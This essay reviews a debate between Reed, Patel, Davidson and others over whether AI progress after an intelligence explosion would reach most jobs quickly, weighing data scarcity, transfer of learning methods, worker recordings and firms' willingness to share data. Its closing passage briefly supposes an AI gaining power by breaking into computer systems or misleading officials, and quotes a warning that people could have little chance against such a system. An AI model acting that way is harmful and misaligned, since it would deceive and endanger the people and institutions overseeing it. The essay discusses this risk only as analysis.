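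Reed starts from the claim that AI gets good at what it practises. A model could outscore Stanford law graduates on the bar exam and still lose at tic-tac-toe. Mechanize says each of its reinforcement learning environments takes one engineer a week to build and is meant to fix one failure in a leading model. Reed thinks companies wouldn't need to fix failures one at a time if learning one skill brought many others with it. He admits that reinforcement learning may generalise better than this suggests, but he expects companies would have shown it by now if it did.

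AI models have little to practise on for most jobs. The internet has plenty of advice on how to negotiate but very few records of negotiations. Programming is the main exception, because the text that programmers leave behind is the work itself. Reed compares training AI for other jobs to teaching AlphaZero chess from commentary without any games. He guesses that reaching today's coding ability without the internet would have taken tens of billions of hours of human labour, and thinks most other kinds of work are in that position now. He therefore thinks better sample efficiency wouldn't help.

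That last step is too strong. Medical students learn a lot from textbooks before they treat anyone, and most jobs have left some records, even if they are scattered and private. A learner as efficient as a person could learn much more from that material than today's models can. Reed is more convincing in saying that the records are scarce and that AI companies don't own most of them.

He also doubts that companies can simulate the missing practice, partly because they couldn't tell whether the simulation was any good without access to the real task. In programming, for example, the people who maintain the software would reject almost half of the SWE-bench solutions that automatic graders accept. A company that used such scores to choose between two learning algorithms might pick the worse one.

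His second reason comes from the economists Ludwig von Mises and Friedrich Hayek, who argued that markets produce information no planner could calculate in advance. For example, nobody knows what customers will pay for a new product until it is on the market. Reed spends weeks planning his strategy for the board game Twilight Imperium, then finds the plan useless within five minutes of a 12-hour game because the other players do things he hadn't foreseen.

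This second reason shows that AI would have to act in the world and wait for results, as company founders do, but not that it would need a huge amount of data first. Founders also start without knowing what customers want and learn from a few small trials.

Reed concludes that most abilities outside coding will have to come from using AI throughout the economy. He acknowledges that an AI company could instead recreate parts of the economy itself, for example by building factories and paying the workers to wear cameras, but thinks that would also be slow and expensive. He tells readers to discount his argument because he would like its conclusion to be true.

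Progress could still accelerate if it depended on data from deployment. Cunningham and colleagues describe a wider loop in which more capable AI raises revenue and so brings in more data. The loop's strength is how much revenue responds to capability, multiplied by how much capability responds to data. If 1% more capability raised revenue by 2%, and 1% more data raised capability by 0.2%, the loop would contribute 0.4 to a total that has to exceed 1 for progress to accelerate. Their central estimates put the research loop at about 0.6 today, so adding 0.4 would bring the total to about 1. The 2% and 0.2% are only illustrations, and the data loop would probably run more slowly than the software loop.

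### What self-driving cars suggest

AlphaZero needed only four hours of self-play to master chess. Developers of self-driving cars have similarly let systems improve over many rounds of their own experience, but have needed decades. Transformer cites this comparison from Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who attribute the difference to safety and practical limits on how quickly each round can happen. A car can't learn from a million crashes the way a chess program can learn from a million lost games, and a simulator contains only the situations its builders have thought of or recorded.

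The case is weaker against an AI that learns efficiently. As Transformer also points out, a teenager needs about 20 hours of practice to learn to drive, many orders of magnitude less than Waymo's cars needed. But the teenager has already spent 16 years learning how objects and people move. An AI that had only worked inside a data centre would lack much of that background, though video might supply some of it.

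Even a perfect self-driving system would have to prove that it was safe, and better learning doesn't shorten that test. If human drivers cause a death about once in 100 million miles, a regulator would need to see roughly 300 million miles without a death to be 95% confident that a new system is no worse. A thousand cars driving 100 miles a day would take about eight years to cover that distance, and ten thousand cars would take ten months.

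Few jobs need as much reliability as driving does. If an AI drafts a bad advertisement, the company loses a little money and someone can correct the ad the same day. Self-driving is therefore a better guide to automating surgery or air traffic control than to automating office work.

### Why Patel changed his mind

Until this autumn, Dwarkesh Patel held a view close to Reed's, that AI would need huge numbers of expert demonstrations in every field. In June he wrote on the Dwarkesh Podcast site that data was "the real driver of progress". His evidence was that freely available models trail the best commercial ones by only about four months. A rival can collect training data by asking a commercial model questions, but can't see the training tricks or settings behind it. If those drove most of the progress, catching up would be harder.

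He also argued on the Dwarkesh Podcast site that AI can't practise some skills inside a data centre, such as making a profit from day trading or helping a candidate win an election. Results may take months or years, and nobody can rerun an election a thousand times with small changes to see which decision mattered. An AI would therefore have to learn from very few examples.

By 13 November Patel expected AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly as early as 2027. He says rapid progress in mathematics was a major reason. In 2023, models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2025 they won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and this autumn one solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Toby Ord had recently written that there was very little evidence that AI could ask powerful questions or find deep new fields of mathematics. Patel answers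 that AI solved the Millennium problem without being able to do either.

Patel thinks AI research suits such systems even better than mathematics does. Mathematicians want to understand why a result is true, whereas an AI company can use a method that makes training cheaper even if nobody understands it. He also cites METR's work at Anthropic and figures from OpenAI. At OpenAI, the tenth of researchers who used AI most increased their use of coding agents from about $1,000 a day at the start of the summer to more than $7,000 by the end of August. These figures measure use, which is only indirect evidence of how much the agents help.

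Patel bases his argument that gains in AI research would carry over to other work on a comparison with past models. He agrees that today's AI is worse than people at almost everything. He says GPT-6 has narrow abilities, as GPT-3 did, but does basically everything far better than GPT-3. If automated research made that much progress in one year, he expects the resulting AI to be capable in the general way people are.

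Cindy Wu objected that somebody has to define each measure of progress before AI can improve on it, and that turning vague goals into scores that AI can't cheat on is most of the work. Patel replied with measures that don't depend on any particular method, such as how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game, or whether a model trained on writing from before 1700 works out general relativity. He also noted that pretraining text improved mainly through new filters and synthetic text, which machine learning researchers made without being experts in the subjects covered.

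Patel's comparison has a weak point, because AI companies had outside help between GPT-3 and GPT-6. Customers reported failures throughout that time, and the companies bought a great deal of outside data, which his pretraining experiment didn't cover. He has good evidence that AI research will speed up a great deal, but less evidence that a sped-up year without that help would bring the same breadth.

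### Trained networks and learning algorithms

In his Forethought essay, Tom Davidson answers the sceptics by distinguishing what a network has learned from the procedure that trained it. He accepts that trained networks transfer badly, since one trained on chess can't play Go. But AlphaZero's training procedure produced strong players of both games, and the transformer, developed for language, also works for images, sound and robot control. Similarly, a physicist can't step into a doctor's job but could have learned medicine with the same brain. Davidson expects AI to design a very efficient learning procedure during the intelligence explosion and then use it to learn ordinary jobs.

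His examples show that learning procedures can transfer widely, but none shows what he needs, a procedure developed on digital tasks that learns physical and social work from little data. AlphaZero moved between board games that have complete rules and no hidden information, and a computer can play each of them millions of times. The transformer moved into quite different fields, but it needs a lot of data, and researchers in each field trained it on a large collection of examples. Its history suggests that the ability to use a lot of data transfers well, but it is much weaker evidence about the ability to learn from little data.

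Human learning is the best of the three examples, because people do learn new jobs from little data. Davidson finds it striking that a brain evolved for hunting on the savanna can do abstract maths. However, that brain evolved in the physical world, among other people, and then turned out to be good at symbols, whereas AI would have to start with symbols and then learn to deal with the physical world and other people. All such examples are also subject to selection bias, since people remember the methods that spread to other fields and forget the many that didn't.

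Davidson's second argument is that AI companies can aim for transfer, which evolution never did. They could develop learning methods on programming and maths, then test them on tasks they weren't designed for, such as playing World of Warcraft or using specialist accounting software or old government computer systems. They would keep the methods that transferred and check the best on some real jobs. He thinks a method that works on such different digital tasks would very probably work on real jobs too.

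That test varies the subject matter much more than the conditions of learning. Almost all digital tasks give quick feedback and allow another try, and mistakes do no harm. Managing a building site offers none of this. A more demanding version would include tasks that the AI can attempt only once and whose results arrive weeks later. Reed doubts that a company could judge learning methods at all without a varied set of real problems. Davidson replies that the data centre wouldn't be sealed off, because AI companies would still have customers and could pay experts for information about their work.

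Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and his former student Khurram Javed go further than Reed. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, they call synthetic data "a big mistake" and argue that the world is far more complex than any simulator, so an AI has to keep learning from its own experience. They founded a company to build systems that learn this way.

Evidence from robotics is more favourable to Davidson. Vedder argues in *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda* that the field is adopting the recipe behind language models, with large-scale imitation followed by reinforcement learning in simulation. The imitation stage needs a great deal of recorded behaviour, though, and Vedder treats building the simulations from real recordings as the main problem left to solve.

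### Recording people at work

Even if Davidson is right about learning, AI companies would still need some data on each job. He imagines 1,000 people in one occupation recording their screens and wearing head cameras for four months. That would yield about 330 years of experience (1,000 × 4 ÷ 12), or roughly eight full careers. An event that a typical worker encounters once in ten years would appear about 33 times in the recordings.

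AI companies could afford these recordings. A working year is about 2,000 hours, so at $50 an hour they would cost $33 million for one occupation and $33 billion for a thousand. The latter is on the same scale as the companies' spending on computing. The cost could be much lower, because the workers would be doing their jobs anyway and would need only a bonus for being filmed.

Filming more people doesn't make any single recording longer. If a thousand people are filmed for four months, none of the recordings will show whether a hire made in the first week was still a good idea after two years. To learn skills like hiring, the AI would need older records or would have to wait. Davidson also expects slower progress in jobs that only one person does, since the AI would have to follow that person around like an apprentice.

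Transformer reports doubts that recordings of this kind are structured enough for current training methods. Davidson's plan relies on better methods, developed during the explosion, that can learn from messy experience as people do. If those methods fell short, companies would again have to build tasks by hand for every occupation.

### Whether companies would share their data

Davidson is more uncertain whether organisations would let AI companies have the data. A firm's private know-how often keeps it ahead of its competitors, and it would lose that advantage if an AI company trained on the know-how and sold the resulting system to everyone. Suppliers of AI to businesses therefore promise never to train on their customers' data.

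Davidson thinks a high enough price could overcome this. AI trained on a firm's data could create far more value across the economy than the firm could earn alone, so an AI company could offer more than the firm's expected future profits, perhaps paid in AI company shares. The extra value is too small today, which would explain why such sales are rare. A chief executive might still refuse, either to keep running the business or because the two sides disagree about what the data is worth. Davidson compares this to countries that go to war even though both would be better off settling.

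In the newsletter version of the essay, Forethought adds an example in which three companies can't reach a deal that would make them all richer. Bread Corp, Butter Corp and Cheese Corp make up a sandwich industry that earns $3 a year.

| Companies that sell their data | Industry profit | What the sellers earn | What each company that keeps its data earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $3 | n/a | $1 |
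| Two | $5 | $1 between them | $4 |
| All three | $9 | $3 each if they share equally | n/a |

No two companies would sell without the third, because their combined earnings would fall from $2 to $1. If all three sell, they have $9 to split, so at least one gets $3 or less and could earn $4 by being the only one to hold out. Davidson isn't sure how realistic the example is.

The AI company could avoid the problem by making every contract void unless all three companies sign. A company that refused would then earn $1, so it would do better to sign for $3. Signing up hundreds of firms together would be much harder, but in an industry of that size no single firm's data is likely to be scarce enough to command such a high price. The holdout also earns $4 only if the AI company can't get its know-how elsewhere, for instance from former employees.

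Davidson considers exclusive deals more promising. In these deals, the AI company adapts a model to one firm's data and lets only that firm use it. The firm keeps its advantage, but the model learns from fewer people. A firm with 20 people in a particular role would generate under seven years of experience in four months and would need almost 17 years to generate the 330 years of experience. Exclusive deals would therefore work only if AI learned about as efficiently as a person.

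Employees may also refuse to make recordings that they expect will lead to the loss of their jobs, or may leave out the tricks that make them good at the work. Firms may not trust the AI company to honor their agreement, and many are slow to adopt any new technology.

Davidson is less worried about the law. Companies already hand sensitive information to cloud providers under standard agreements, and could adapt a model on their own computers. AI should also become good at removing protected details. He still expects real delays in heavily regulated industries.

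All these obstacles are weaker where competition is strong. Once one firm in an industry has automated most of its work, its rivals will find it hard to avoid doing the same. A public hospital or a local monopoly would face much less pressure. Reed thinks the owners of data on real economic activity have more power than they realise and should use it, as Ukraine already does. He sees an opportunity for Europe, with its long industrial history. He also thinks AI companies may respond by entering industries themselves, one after another.

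### One year or many

Davidson guesses that AI would learn to automate most work in competitive industries within a year of the intelligence explosion. Three four-month rounds of recording would fill that year, leaving no time to negotiate contracts or recruit workers. If negotiations took a year and the first recordings were unusable, as Reed suspects first attempts would be, the process would take nearer two years, even with a learning algorithm as good as Davidson expects.

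Transformer summarises the sceptics' estimate as perhaps five years, perhaps 20 and perhaps longer. This isn't directly comparable with Davidson's figure, because it includes the time needed for the breakthroughs in learning that he assumes AI will already have made. Some of the difference is therefore a disagreement about the intelligence explosion itself, and the rest is about how quickly its gains would reach the wider economy, including sectors such as hotels and hospitals.

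AI researchers are similarly divided. *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) brought together OpenAI co-founder John Schulman, Beren Millidge and Charlie O'Neill. According to 张's Chinese-language report on the discussion, *我们距离RSI还有多远*, Schulman expected AI to surpass top experts at all intellectual work done on a computer in three to four years. Millidge suggested that if no intelligence explosion had happened by 2036, the most likely reason would be that AI excelled on every benchmark but never closed the gap between simulation and reality. In the November debate hosted by Patel, Ege Erdil predicted robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed by next year, but kept 2040 as his median for full automation.

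Some delays would remain even if AI had enough data about jobs. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expects very fast progress but accepts that AI will have to wait for experiments that can't be hurried. Transformer gives the example of a drug meant to slow ageing, which might take 60 years to test.

One reader of Davidson's newsletter agrees with him about learning algorithms but gives more weight to the difficulty of gathering data and fitting AI into organisations. The reader is unsure what this would mean for military power and social influence. AI could gain both without being able to do most jobs, since it wouldn't need to know how to run a hotel to break into computer systems or mislead officials. Paul Christiano told Patel that people could have very little chance against even a system trained entirely inside a data centre. If he is right, a data shortage that kept AI out of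 most jobs for ten years would give workers time to adjust, but governments would not have the same ten years to prepare for the danger.
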